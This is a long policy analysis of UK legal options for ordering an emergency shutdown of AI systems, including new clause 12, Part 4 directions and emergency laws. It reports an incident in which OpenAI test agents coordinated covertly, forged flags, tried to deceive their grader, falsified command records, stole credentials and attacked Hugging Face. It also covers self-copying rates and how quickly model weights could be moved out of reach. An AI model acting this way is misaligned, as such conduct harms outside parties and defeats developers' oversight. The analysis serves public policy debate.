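The definition of superintelligence matters much more for a ban than for a shutdown order. A minister who orders a shutdown can point to the damage a system is doing without deciding whether it is superintelligent, but a ban has to identify the forbidden system before it exists. New clause 12 describes systems that can escape human oversight and upend international stability. That description would be little use for a ban, because a developer might discover only after training a model that it fitted the description. A workable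 ban would probably need something inspectors can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing power a developer plans to use. Any such limit would catch some harmless models and might miss a dangerous one trained more efficiently.

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill had not become law by early December. The Commons sets aside only a few Fridays each session for private members' bills, and a single MP's objection can stop a bill that has run out of time from going further that day. Without the Government's help, Sobel's bill will most likely lapse when the session ends.

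## What kind of emergency would justify a shutdown

New clause 12 would have let ministers order a shutdown only in an "AI security or operational emergency". Under the text that UK Parliament published, the Secretary of State needed reasonable grounds to believe that there was a compromise to one or more "relevant" network and information systems, that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused it or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to any of these:

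- large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services
- significant degradation of the United Kingdom's national security, defence or intelligence capabilities
- severe, large-scale harm to human life

### How high the bar is

Only the last of these outcomes involves deaths or injuries. A week without trains could qualify even if nobody came to harm.

The wording also sets a lower bar than "catastrophic" suggests. "Reasonable grounds to believe" means more than suspicion but less than proof. "Reasonable likelihood" is an even lower standard. In asylum cases, British courts have taken similar words to mean a real risk, which can be well below an even chance. Since the compromise only had to contribute to the harm, a minister with good evidence could have acted on a modest chance that an attack would help cause large-scale disruption.

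The sponsors described a stricter test. Sobel told MPs on 16 June that the clause defined catastrophic risk in line with the "high impact threshold" of the national risk register, the Government's public list of emergencies that could strike the country. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026), the official record of the debate, the Labour MP Melanie Ward went further and equated catastrophic risk with the top grade on the register's five-point impact scale, which is also called "catastrophic". But the clause mentioned neither the register nor its scale, and a court would start from the words of the clause.

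The difference matters in cases like the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. By Sobel's figures, the attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. "Large-scale disruption to essential services" fairly describes the attack, but it would not rank near the top of a scale that includes a severe pandemic. If the sponsors wanted the register's threshold, they needed to include it.

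The test also covered only "relevant" systems, broadly those behind the essential activities that the Bill protects, and the Government had kept food, retail and car manufacturing outside the Bill's main rules. Matt Western, the Labour MP who chairs Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy, argued in the same debate that a collapse of the food supply would itself threaten life. A catastrophic AI-led attack that emptied the supermarkets could therefore have fallen outside the clause, unless ministers had already used their power to add food distribution to the Bill.

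The test in new clause 12 concerned only the danger, and the minister did not have to believe that a shutdown would reduce it. The Government's own vendor-related directions, by contrast, are available only if the minister considers them necessary and proportionate. Ward told MPs that new clause 12 "includes proportionality", but it contains no such requirement.

### Five hard cases

**A criminal group attacks hospitals from British servers.** The Commons version did not reach a group's private software, but if the criminals misused a popular commercial model, it would have covered a British data centre running that model, because anyone can subscribe to it. Such misuse is a realistic prospect. Clement-Jones told peers in January that Anthropic had detected the first documented large-scale cyber-espionage campaign using AI agents, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The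 clause covered "autonomous or non-autonomous means", so it would not have mattered whether the AI acted by itself or a person directed each step.

Compulsion would be needed against a private operator rather than the provider of a popular model, which can close the criminals' account and has every reason to do so.

The minister would also have needed to know which AI system was responsible. Burnham's evidence in the Department for Work and Pensions case was the speed of the attack. Speed may suggest that AI was involved, but it is not enough to identify the model or to trace it to a building in Britain.

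**Agents escape from a test and break into other systems.** The Commons version would not normally have covered this case either, because the system was unreleased, but ministers' lawyers could have tried two arguments. The first is that developers also test models that are already on sale, so the "AI system" might count as available even though the escaped copy was not. The second is that large data centres are essential services under the Bill, so a developer that hands its model to one to run has arguably made it available to the operator of an essential service, though a judge might find this strained. Under the wider Lords wording, ministers would not have needed either argument.

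Neither version would cover a company training a powerful model that has not compromised anything, because both require a compromise. The Bill defines "compromise" fairly broadly. A Government amendment in UK Parliament's list of 26 August copies a definition from elsewhere in the Bill, which covers unauthorised access to a system and "anything which enables such access". An agent that had collected the passwords to a power company's control room would probably have caused a compromise before using them. So would a model that tampered with the network of the data centre where it was training, if that data centre was large enough for the Bill to protect.

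A model does not meet the clause's test merely by being capable of great harm. A minister might argue that a model able to break into anything is itself something that enables access, but the clause treated the compromise and the AI system that caused it as separate things, and this argument would make them the same.

**A hostile state floods social media with AI-generated lies.** Several MPs raised disinformation on 16 June. The Conservative spokesman pointed out that accounts posing as Scottish independence supporters had gone quiet when Iran shut down its internet. A much larger campaign of that kind might degrade national security. But the social network would be working as designed and nobody would have broken into it, so there would be no compromise in the ordinary sense. The Bill's definition does include anything that compromises the "authenticity" of data, and a determined minister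 might rely on that word. It is better read as covering tampering with data, since a false post is still an authentic copy of what its author wrote. This gap seems sensible, because without it a minister could order the shutdown of an AI service over what people were using it to say.

The Bill's shutdown power could cover an ordinary software fault that AI makes worse. Suppose a bad update crashes one hospital's patient records, and an AI tool that manages NHS servers then installs the same update everywhere else. There has been no attack, but the Bill counts anything that damages a system's availability or reliability as a compromise. The other conditions are also met, because the tool is available to operators of essential services, it contributed to the failure, and the disruption is large. If the tool ran in a British data centre, a minister could order the shutdown of the tool or the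 whole building, even though an engineer could fix the fault by reversing the update.

The hardest part would be establishing that AI had contributed at all. PauseAI UK (2026) points out in written evidence to MPs that engineers can trace an ordinary bug through the program's instructions, whereas an AI system's behaviour comes from patterns it learned in training that no person wrote or reviewed. The group also objected that the Bill, as it then stood, classed incidents by effects such as the number of users affected, not by whether AI was involved.

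### What the sponsors said the power was for

Sobel cited the threats of AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres when describing the amendment to MPs on 2 June. Sobel said ministers could act when things went wrong or on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong" (Parallel Parliament).

The clause dealt with the first threat, apart from the gaps already described. ControlAI hoped it would also deal with the second, but it did not, because a developer can train a dangerous model without compromising anything. Sobel, one of the sponsors, told the Telegraph, in a remark that ControlAI reproduces, that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike" in the harm it caused. If so, a power that becomes available only after the first break-in comes too late.

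The Bill already contained a model for an earlier trigger. Narayan told MPs on 16 June that a Part 4 direction is available where a compromise, "or the threat of it", creates a risk to national security. Adding similar words to new clause 12 would have closed part of the gap. Narayan's reply to Sobel covered the Part 4 power, which the Government considered an adequate substitute, but did not address the wording of the test.

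One good reason to require an actual compromise is that other people can check whether it has happened. A minister acting on a prediction would have to rely on test results or warnings from inside a company, which are hard to interpret in advance. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those signs look obvious now, but it is much less clear whether they would have justified closing a data centre full of other people's files in June.

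The Lords redraft appeared in August, after the Hugging Face attack, and kept the requirement for a compromise. Clement-Jones's separate clause on AISI had a trigger that applied sooner. Its powers would have applied whenever an advanced system's capabilities posed a "material risk" to the security of essential systems, even if nothing had happened yet. Of all the amendments, this came closest to what Sobel had described in June. But the clause referred to suspending a system's "provision or deployment" and did not mention training. AISI's general power to require "remedial action" arguably extended to a training run, but the drafting did not make that clear. Of these measures, only Sobel's proposed ban clearly covered development.

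### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that AI systems can get out of their developers' control is the incident of July 2026. OpenAI let outside researchers examine it, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in unusual detail what happened between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

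OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. All the agents could install software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent began leaving messages by creating folders in the store's temporary files. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

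Within hours the agents had worked out how to forge the flags. But they wrongly assumed that the automated marking program would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to other agents. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. The attackers, about 700 in all, seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the marking program worked. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway.

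Some agents found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. Investigators saw this in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, always on a small scale.

The damage to Hugging Face was serious. Axios reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its live servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. In OpenAI's own systems, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, shows that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI realised the agents were its own only on 20 July, nine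 days after the attack began. Such delays could weaken a shutdown power.

The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company could remove unpublished information from their report. They had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. These limits make the exact numbers uncertain but give little reason to doubt the main events, which OpenAI has acknowledged.

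If the same thing had happened in a British data centre, new clause 12 would probably not have applied. The agents were in a test, it is doubtful that a website for sharing AI models counts as a "relevant" system, and nobody lost an essential service. The Lords version would have removed only the first obstacle, the test. Supporters of the power can fairly answer that a last resort should not be available for an incident of this size, and that the incident matters as a warning. One of the investigators calls it a "major warning shot" in a personal article for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last one.

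The incident shows that a large group of agents can organise itself and attack an outside company without any human instruction, and that the developer can fail to notice for days. It does not show that agents would set out to disable a hospital or a power grid, since these agents were pursuing a better mark. That is only partly reassuring, because agents pursuing a mark could do serious damage to a hospital if its computers were in the way.

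### Attacks on British services

The evidence for the other threat, AI-assisted attacks, is more ordinary. Ward told MPs that the country had faced 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in a year, more than double the year before. According to Western, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre put the rate at about four a week in April, which is much the same. PauseAI UK, citing the centre's annual review, reports a 50 per cent rise in "highly significant" incidents, a more serious category.

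These figures cover every kind of attack and don't show how many involved AI. The Synnovis attack and the 2020 attack that cut off online services for about 135,000 residents of Redcar and Cleveland did not involve the kind of agents that caused alarm in 2026. The jump in AI-assisted attacks reported to the centre in November is more relevant, although some of it may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

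AISI has directly measured what the models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which PauseAI UK quotes, found that models could complete some hacking tasks that normally need a person with ten years' experience, and that the length of hacking task they could finish without help was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also tested whether models could copy themselves to other machines, and their success rate rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to over 60 per cent in 2025. PauseAI UK, which campaigns against advanced AI, chose the figures that helped its case, but they are AISI's own. They are also a year old and predate Claude Mythos.

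The requirement that AI "contributed to" a compromise was meant to reserve the shutdown power for a special kind of emergency. But AI-assisted attacks are increasing, and once most attackers use AI to write emails or navigate networks, almost every serious attack will meet that requirement. Only the meaning of "catastrophic risk" will then distinguish an AI emergency from the serious attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre routinely handles.

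### The sceptics

Ministers have mostly argued that ordinary security is the right answer. On the day of the Commons debate, the minister answering for the Government in the Lords said that "many of the basic mitigants" would make the new models less effective as weapons, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These are familiar measures, such as installing updates promptly and limiting what each account can do. They work against attackers anywhere in the world, whether or not those attackers use AI, and nobody has to decide whether an emergency has begun. Money for protecting hospitals would probably do more good if spent on these measures than on a shutdown line to a data centre.

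The argument is a weaker case against having any emergency power. Making attacks less effective will not stop all of them, and a last resort is meant for those that succeed. The advice also depends on organisations following it, and Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, complained on 16 June that large companies were still not doing enough.

A related objection is that the law should not single out AI. A minister told the Bill's committee in February that doing so would give "undue priority" to one source of risk, as TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* records. A hospital without its records is in the same trouble whether a person, an AI agent or a faulty update caused it. This is a good argument against a special test for AI, and the software-fault case supports it. But it is equally consistent with a power to shut down any dangerous system, and the Government has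 since moved slightly towards singling out AI by accepting special reporting rules for incidents involving it.

Other doubts concern loss of control. No AI system has yet caused anything like the harm that new clause 12 describes, and much of the evidence comes from tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the July attack as unsafe. This is OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards, but agents are plausibly watched less closely in tests than in products. Some models have also behaved strategically during evaluations, though it is hard to know what this implies for ordinary use. Even officials who take the danger seriously tend to place it in the future. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke in October 2025 of "potential future risks" from systems that might evade human control, and said it would be reckless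 to ignore them.

Loss of control over a group of agents has now happened, so the danger is harder to call speculative than it was before July. It is still uncertain whether a future system could do lasting damage to a country before anyone stopped it. People who think this unlikely can still support a power limited to actual attacks, which is roughly what the Commons text provided. Those who think it likely have more reason to be dissatisfied with that text, because they would expect its conditions to be met only when it was too late.

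One peer suggested in January that both camps should worry first about Britain's reliance on a few foreign-owned technologies. In Westminster Brief's *AI Systems*, the peer argues that this reliance will leave the country unable to act as a sovereign state "long before any dramatic accident or attack", and cites a £240 million Ministry of Defence contract with the American software company Palantir. New clause 12 would not have covered this danger under any reading, because a supplier that withdraws its service has not used AI to compromise anything.

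## Whether ministers already have the power

Supporters of new clause 12 argue that no existing statute clearly lets the Government order an emergency shutdown of an AI system. If so, ministers would have to work out which law they were acting under before ordering one. The clause would have duplicated an existing power if a statute already clearly allows such an order.

Narayan disputed the need for the clause when answering MPs on 16 June. Narayan said a direction under Part 4 of the Bill could make a regulated entity stop using an AI model and isolate it. Two older laws are also relevant: the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which Sobel cited as a precedent for the clause, and section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, which lets ministers suspend communications networks.

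Narayan's answer depended on a Bill that Parliament had not yet passed. The Government was still planning to pass it on 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Until Part 4 is in force, ministers have only the powers in older laws.

### Directions under Part 4

The Bill as introduced gave ministers one way to direct a regulated entity, in clause 43. In August the Government tabled amendments (in UK Parliament's list of the 26th) that widened that clause and added the vendor-related direction, which concerns an organisation's suppliers.

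A minister can issue a clause 43 direction when a compromise of a computer system, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk and the minister considers the direction necessary and proportionate. British statutes usually leave "national security" undefined, and the courts give ministers considerable discretion in judging it. The recipient must do, or not do, whatever the direction specifies, which might mean changing how it manages its systems or disconnecting some of them.

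Clause 43 originally covered only regulated entities. These include large data centres, generally those with at least one megawatt of computing load, or ten megawatts if the data centre serves only its owner's business. The August amendments would let ministers add, by regulation, anyone whose work they consider essential to the economy or to daily life in any part of the country, and anyone who supplies goods or services without which that work would be at risk of disruption. If hospitals came to depend on a company's AI model, ministers could add the company. But the test is how much the country relies on a company, so a laboratory with a dangerous model and no customers would not meet it.

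Both Houses would normally have to approve such regulations in advance. In an urgent case the minister could make them at once, and they would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. Anything ministers had already done under the regulations would remain valid. A minister could therefore add an AI provider and give it a direction on the same day.

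To issue a vendor-related direction, the minister must consider that an organisation's use, or potential use, of another party's goods or services could put national security at risk, but no security compromise need have occurred. ITPro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures* lists the possible results as extra security measures, a phased withdrawal or, in the most serious cases, a ban on acquiring a supplier's products. Baroness Lloyd said the powers would let ministers act "before a threat materializes".

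Ministers could shorten the normal procedure. They would not have to consult the customer or the supplier if they thought that doing so would harm national security. A direction must give the customer a reasonable period to do anything it requires, but the amendments do not require such a period for a prohibition. A minister could therefore tell a power company to stop using a named AI model the same day. Ministers could also set up a scheme obliging certain organisations to refer planned purchases to them. Mondaq reports that Lord Holmes, a peer who has long worked on AI regulation, warned that companies might have to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office before signing them.

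Under the Bill as introduced, an organisation that disobeyed a clause 43 direction could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The August amendments apply the same penalty provisions to vendor-related directions. Ministers can also have a regulator monitor compliance.

### What a direction could not do

Narayan's example was about the user of a model. If a water company obeys a direction to stop using a model and isolate it, the company is safer, but the model keeps running for everyone else. A shutdown order would have to go to whoever runs the model or the building it runs in.

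Clause 43 appears to cover large data centres because they are regulated entities, but under the August amendments the compromise, or the threat of one, must concern a system that the recipient of a direction uses for its own essential work. If an AI system in a Slough data centre is breaking into a hospital, the compromised system is the hospital's. Read literally, the clause lets the minister direct the hospital but not the data centre.

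Government lawyers could reply that the Bill's definition of a compromise includes "unauthorised" exploitation of a system, and that a customer who rents machines and uses them for hacking is probably breaking the data centre's rules. This is a good argument against a cloud company, which owns the machines, but a weaker one against a landlord whose tenant has brought its own computers, because the landlord's systems may be working perfectly. New clause 12 avoided this problem by allowing the minister to act against the data centre where the AI was running if any relevant system was compromised.

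Part 4 also contains no general duty to install shutdown equipment in advance, though a minister could perhaps direct one operator to install it in response to a particular threat. Ministers might be able to impose a wider duty under clause 29, which lets them make regulations about the security of essential systems. Both versions of the kill-switch amendment would have added to that clause. If clause 29 is already broad enough, the Government could require much of what the amendment's sponsors wanted without any new power. Ministers have announced no plan to do so.

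### Emergency regulations

The Civil Contingencies Act lets the Government make temporary law quickly. The King makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.

The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in part of the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare covers loss of life, injury, and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. A large AI-led attack on hospitals or the electricity grid would qualify. The event can take place outside the country, so an attack launched from abroad would also count.

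Ministers must also be satisfied of several other things:

- the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it
- the need is urgent
- existing law might not be effective enough, or relying on it, or even finding out whether they can rely on it, would risk serious delay

The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights, but they can otherwise do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They can allow the Government to requisition or destroy property, let ministers issue orders, and make it an offence to disobey. The Act would easily allow regulations that ordered the owner of a British data centre to cut the power and let police or engineers enter if the owner refused.

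This seriously weakens the supporters' premise. In an emergency as grave as the one new clause 12 describes, ministers could probably lawfully order a shutdown under a statute that has existed since 2004. They could also act earlier, because the Act covers an emergency that is "about to occur", while the clause required an actual compromise.

Sobel's use of the Act as a precedent still has some force. Parliament has already trusted ministers with emergency powers far broader than a shutdown order, so the idea of such an order should not be shocking. But if ministers already have those powers, it is unclear why they need another. The case for a new power has to be that emergency regulations would be a slow and clumsy way to order a shutdown.

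No government made emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 in its first twenty years. During the Covid pandemic, ministers used public health law and then a new Act of Parliament instead. It is unclear how well the procedure would work overnight if officials were unsure which data centre was involved. An offence under the regulations carries at most three months in prison, which may not deter a large company. The Act places planning duties on bodies such as councils, the emergency services and utilities, but not on AI developers.

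Much of the problem is a lack of preparation. Officials could draft the regulations now, discuss them with the main data centre operators and keep them ready, which would cost little. In October the Government was only beginning such work. Narayan's written statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), announced "first steps" towards a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The National Cyber Security Centre and AISI were helping to develop the plan. The statement set out no new legal power for containing an incident, which suggests that the Government expected to rely on existing laws or companies' cooperation.

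If Part 4 becomes law, ministers will also have to consider, before making emergency regulations, whether a direction would be enough. This should not delay them much, because they need only think that a direction might not be effective enough, and the dispute over whose system is compromised would give them a reason to think so.

### Switching off the network

Under section 132 of the Communications Act, a minister who reasonably believes it necessary for national security, or to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, can require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service. The order can cover all of a company's business or only particular services, and it can last indefinitely. A company that breaches the suspension or restriction commits an offence and can be fined.

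A minister could use section 132 to disconnect a single data centre, although people usually discuss it as a power to switch off the internet or the mobile network. The minister would have Ofcom restrict the companies whose cables connect the data centre to the outside world, so that they stopped carrying its traffic. An AI system inside would keep running but could no longer attack a hospital over the internet. The data centre's other customers would lose their connections too, as they would in a power cut, but their machines would stay on, so they would be less likely to lose data.

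Ministers might also be able to use the section to block access to a model hosted abroad, because they could restrict British networks from carrying traffic to or from particular addresses.

An AI developer is not usually a communications provider, so section 132 does not let ministers order it to stop a model. The section also does not require data centres to install anything. Some parts of a data centre may count as facilities associated with a communications network, particularly where telecoms companies connect their equipment to each other's, but that would be a poor basis for an order to close the whole building.

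The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, best known as a surveillance law, could also help in a limited way. It lets a minister give a telecommunications operator a "national security notice" requiring specified steps, including steps to deal with an emergency. The Act defines operators broadly enough to include many online services and perhaps some cloud companies. But a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve the notice, and Parliament designed these notices mainly for cooperation with the intelligence agencies. Using one to close a data centre would invite a legal challenge.

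The police can also ask a court for a warrant to search premises and seize computers used for hacking. This may be the best power to use against an ordinary criminal gang, and it doesn't require a minister. It is poorly suited to an AI agent that has escaped from a test, because hacking offences generally require a person who intended the access or was reckless about the damage.

So the supporters' premise is true in the narrow sense that no British statute contains an AI shutdown power with its own test and procedure. But the Civil Contingencies Act would probably give ministers enough power in a catastrophe, and they could use section 132 to have a building cut off from the internet. The gap is larger for emergencies that are serious but not catastrophic, and for dangers that officials must deal with in minutes.

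### Attempts to bring AI companies into the Bill

Several peers proposed different amendments in the August list to make AI companies regulated entities, which would have brought them within clause 43.

Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's definition of a relevant digital service. The existing rules cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. A company that sells access to a model over the internet may already be providing a cloud service, and the two peers wanted the Government to say whether it was. The rules already apply to some providers based abroad, which must appoint a representative in Britain, so some American AI companies may already be regulated if selling access to a model counts as cloud computing.

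The rules for digital services exempt small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff, but a small AI company can have a powerful model. Kidron proposed that a small provider should lose the exemption if AISI or the data protection regulator found that its service posed a risk out of proportion to its size. She also wanted Ofcom to be able to regulate a data centre below the size threshold if an incident there could have a significant impact on the country. This would have helped with a dangerous system that a criminal or start-up runs on a few racks in a small data centre.

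Lord Tarassenko's proposal would have required digital services that relied on an AI product to follow guidance from AISI, but would have placed no requirements on AI developers themselves. Baroness Harding wanted regulated entities to report cyber threats and near misses within 72 hours; the Bill required them to report only incidents. Lord Birt, a former director-general of the BBC, proposed covering providers of software and digital platforms, which would have included many AI companies without mentioning AI.

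Baroness Lloyd answered for the Government in Grand Committee in September, and ministers did not take up the peers' amendments. There is a reasonable case for refusing them. The existing rules require a company to protect its own systems so that its customers are not cut off. An AI developer could do that perfectly and still sell a model that helped criminals attack everyone else. Adding AI companies to the list would have regulated the reliability of their service more than the danger of their models, though it would have given ministers somebody to address in an emergency.

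By 12 October the Government was less dismissive. Narayan told MPs that it was considering how the Bill could deal with "loss of control risks", including how organisations could identify and report near misses. This was close to what Harding had asked for.

### The amendment of 19 October

A week later the Government tabled its own AI amendment, which Telecompaper describes as a way to understand AI cyber-security incidents and stop them from happening again. The clause leaves the details to regulations, so much of its effect will depend on them.

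Critics described the clause very differently. Smith argued that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, could require developers to test their models, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Miller saw only a power to gather information after an incident. The two accounts are closer than they look, because an investigator who wants to know why an agent attacked a hospital may need to run the model again, and developers could easily ignore an information power without penalties. But Smith describes what ministers might eventually do with the clause, while Miller describes when they could use it, which is after an incident.

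Neither describes a power to order anyone to stop running a model. Regulations to prevent an incident from recurring might require a company to fix a fault, but that would come after an investigation. A minister would need another law to have an AI system switched off immediately.

Smith's objection about foreign companies depends on the Bill's rules for "critical suppliers". If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, Smith argues, the regulator could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier wherever in the world it is. The regulator would first have to designate the developer, and could do so only if the developer supplies a regulated entity directly and a failure on its part could cause significant disruption. An American company that sells a model to the electricity grid's operator could meet that test. Smith also includes developers who publish their models' weights,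 but that is a harder case because a developer that has only published a file may not be supplying the energy company at all.

Lord Ravensdale had proposed in August that regulators should take customers' own contracts into account and designate a supplier only if its failure would pose a systemic risk. That would have reduced the danger Smith describes.

A company designated as a critical supplier is a regulated entity, so a minister could give it a clause 43 direction. If the developer's model had escaped from its control and was interfering with the developer's own servers, the condition about the recipient's own system would probably be met too. This is the shortest route in the Bill to an order addressed to an AI developer. A regulator would have to designate the company first, which would take time, and Britain would still have to make a company in California obey.

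Smith also complained that peers and MPs would have very little time to examine the clause, because the Government introduced it at the last substantive stage for amendments. This is a fair criticism, since the clause leaves so much to regulations. There is less evidence for the complaint about regulatory friction. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. Those delays happened before the clause existed, so they cannot show what effect it would have.

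Miller argues that the clause does too little. A company that never monitored its agents had no oversight to lose, so the companies that most need to report problems may not notice them. The regulations could address this by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do.

### A dangerous model in a British data centre

Suppose a start-up with twenty staff is testing an unreleased AI model on its own computers, in racks it rents at a large data centre near Slough. On a Friday night, the model's agents escape the test environment and begin breaking into the computers of a regional electricity company. The National Cyber Security Centre traces the traffic to the building. Nobody at the start-up answers the phone, and the data centre's night manager fears being sued for cutting off a tenant.

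The table shows what each law would offer if the Bill had passed. The times are estimates, because nobody has used these laws in such a case.

| Law | Who could receive an order | What the order could achieve | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 43 direction | The electricity company, and perhaps the data centre operator | The company isolates its systems; the operator cuts power to the racks | The same night |
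| Vendor-related direction | The electricity company, if it uses the start-up's software | The company stops using it | The same night |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Anyone in Britain, including the start-up and the operator | A full shutdown, by force if necessary | Hours if officials have drafted the regulations, otherwise a day or more |
| Section 132 | The network companies serving the building, through Ofcom | The building loses its outside connections while the model keeps running | Hours |
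| National security notice | The operator, if it counts as a telecommunications operator | Uncertain | After a Judicial Commissioner approves it |
| October amendment | Companies covered by the future regulations | The Government learns what happened | Days or weeks later |

The start-up is the hardest to reach legally. It is not a regulated entity, and ministers could not use the urgent procedure to add it, because no essential service depends on it. Only emergency regulations would clearly let them order it to stop its own model. This limit matters little while nobody there is answering the telephone, but it would matter if staff could be contacted and refused.

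An official would probably call the operator first and ask the night manager to cut the racks off voluntarily, since the tenant has almost certainly broken its contract. If the manager refused, a clause 43 direction would be the quickest order to write, and the dispute over whose system was compromised might not surface until the power was already off. A cautious government lawyer would start preparing emergency regulations at the same time. Because the Bill is not yet law, the lawyer would currently have to start with those regulations or with section 132.

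The sponsors' scheme would have helped most with what happened next, because the operator would already have prepared for such a call. But since the start-up had not released the model, the Commons version would probably not have applied, and the Lords version would have allowed an order only against the whole building.

Suppose instead that the agents have not yet broken into anything, but an employee of the start-up warns the authorities on Friday afternoon that they are about to. Neither version of the kill switch would apply. Section 132, the Civil Contingencies Act and a clause 43 direction to the electricity company could all apply if ministers believed the employee.

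## Whether a British shutdown would stop a dangerous system

All the laws discussed so far work best against machines in a British building. When the Government rejected a kill switch on 11 September, its main objection was that stopping those machines would do little good. The Cabinet Office spokesperson, whose statement LBC printed, said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". With one unstated step added, the argument is:

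1. Companies develop the strongest AI models outside Britain and mostly run them there.
2. Blocking those models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them abroad.
3. So a British switch would achieve little.

The conclusion follows only if the switch is meant to stop development or misuse everywhere. Clement-Jones wanted something narrower, a way to halt a runaway system that threatened British infrastructure, and someone could accept both premises and still want that. To answer him, the Government needs the further premise that a system threatening Britain would usually be running abroad, or could move abroad before anyone stopped it. Whether that is true depends on where the computing takes place and how fast a model can move.

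### Where the computing is

The first premise is largely true. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American, and many of the strongest models that anyone can download are Chinese. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but most of Google's large data centres are in the United States.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent. Britain shared the remaining 10 per cent with every other country, and the researchers called its role marginal. The figures are rough because the group's data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and they are now well over a year old.

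The Government plans for Britain to host much more AI computing capacity. Its Compute Roadmap of July 2025 forecast that Britain would need at least six gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, roughly three times what it had when the Roadmap was published. To attract builders, the Government set up AI growth zones, which offer faster planning decisions and grid connections. By early 2026 it had named sites in Oxfordshire, north-east England, Wales and Scotland. Companies may build less on these sites than ministers hope.

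Even if Britain triples its AI computing capacity, its share of the world's total may not rise, because other countries are building too. A small share is a good reason to doubt that Britain could control the development of AI, but a weaker reason to doubt that ministers need a shutdown power. That need depends on how many dangerous things could happen in British data centres, and tripling capacity would create more opportunities for them.

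Sobel told MPs on 16 June that Greater London was Europe's largest data centre market, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Most of the data centres there hold ordinary servers, which could not train a superintelligence but could run the software that directs an attack.

### What can move, and how quickly

An attack by AI agents needs a model, which usually runs on specialised chips, and an agent program, which passes instructions to the model and carries out the commands it produces. The two can be in different countries. If the program runs in London and uses a model in Virginia, a British order can stop the program, but the program can be copied in seconds, and attackers who have saved its records can restart it in Amsterdam almost at once. Only the company running the model or the American authorities could stop the model itself.

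Models take longer to move because their weights are large. The weights of a big model might plausibly come to one terabyte, which would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and more than two hours over a 1-gigabit one. A small model of 30 gigabytes needs only about four minutes on the slower connection. Whoever receives the copy also needs chips with enough memory to hold it. A single server with eight top-end chips would be enough for the big model, and a customer can rent one in minutes if a cloud company has one free.

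Developers can slow the copying of a model's weights. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 100 megabits per second, copying the big model would take about 22 hours. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 to make its weights harder to steal. Such limits could do more to keep a model within reach of a shutdown order than a faster ministerial decision would. They do not help once a copy has left, and most developers keep backups in more than one place.

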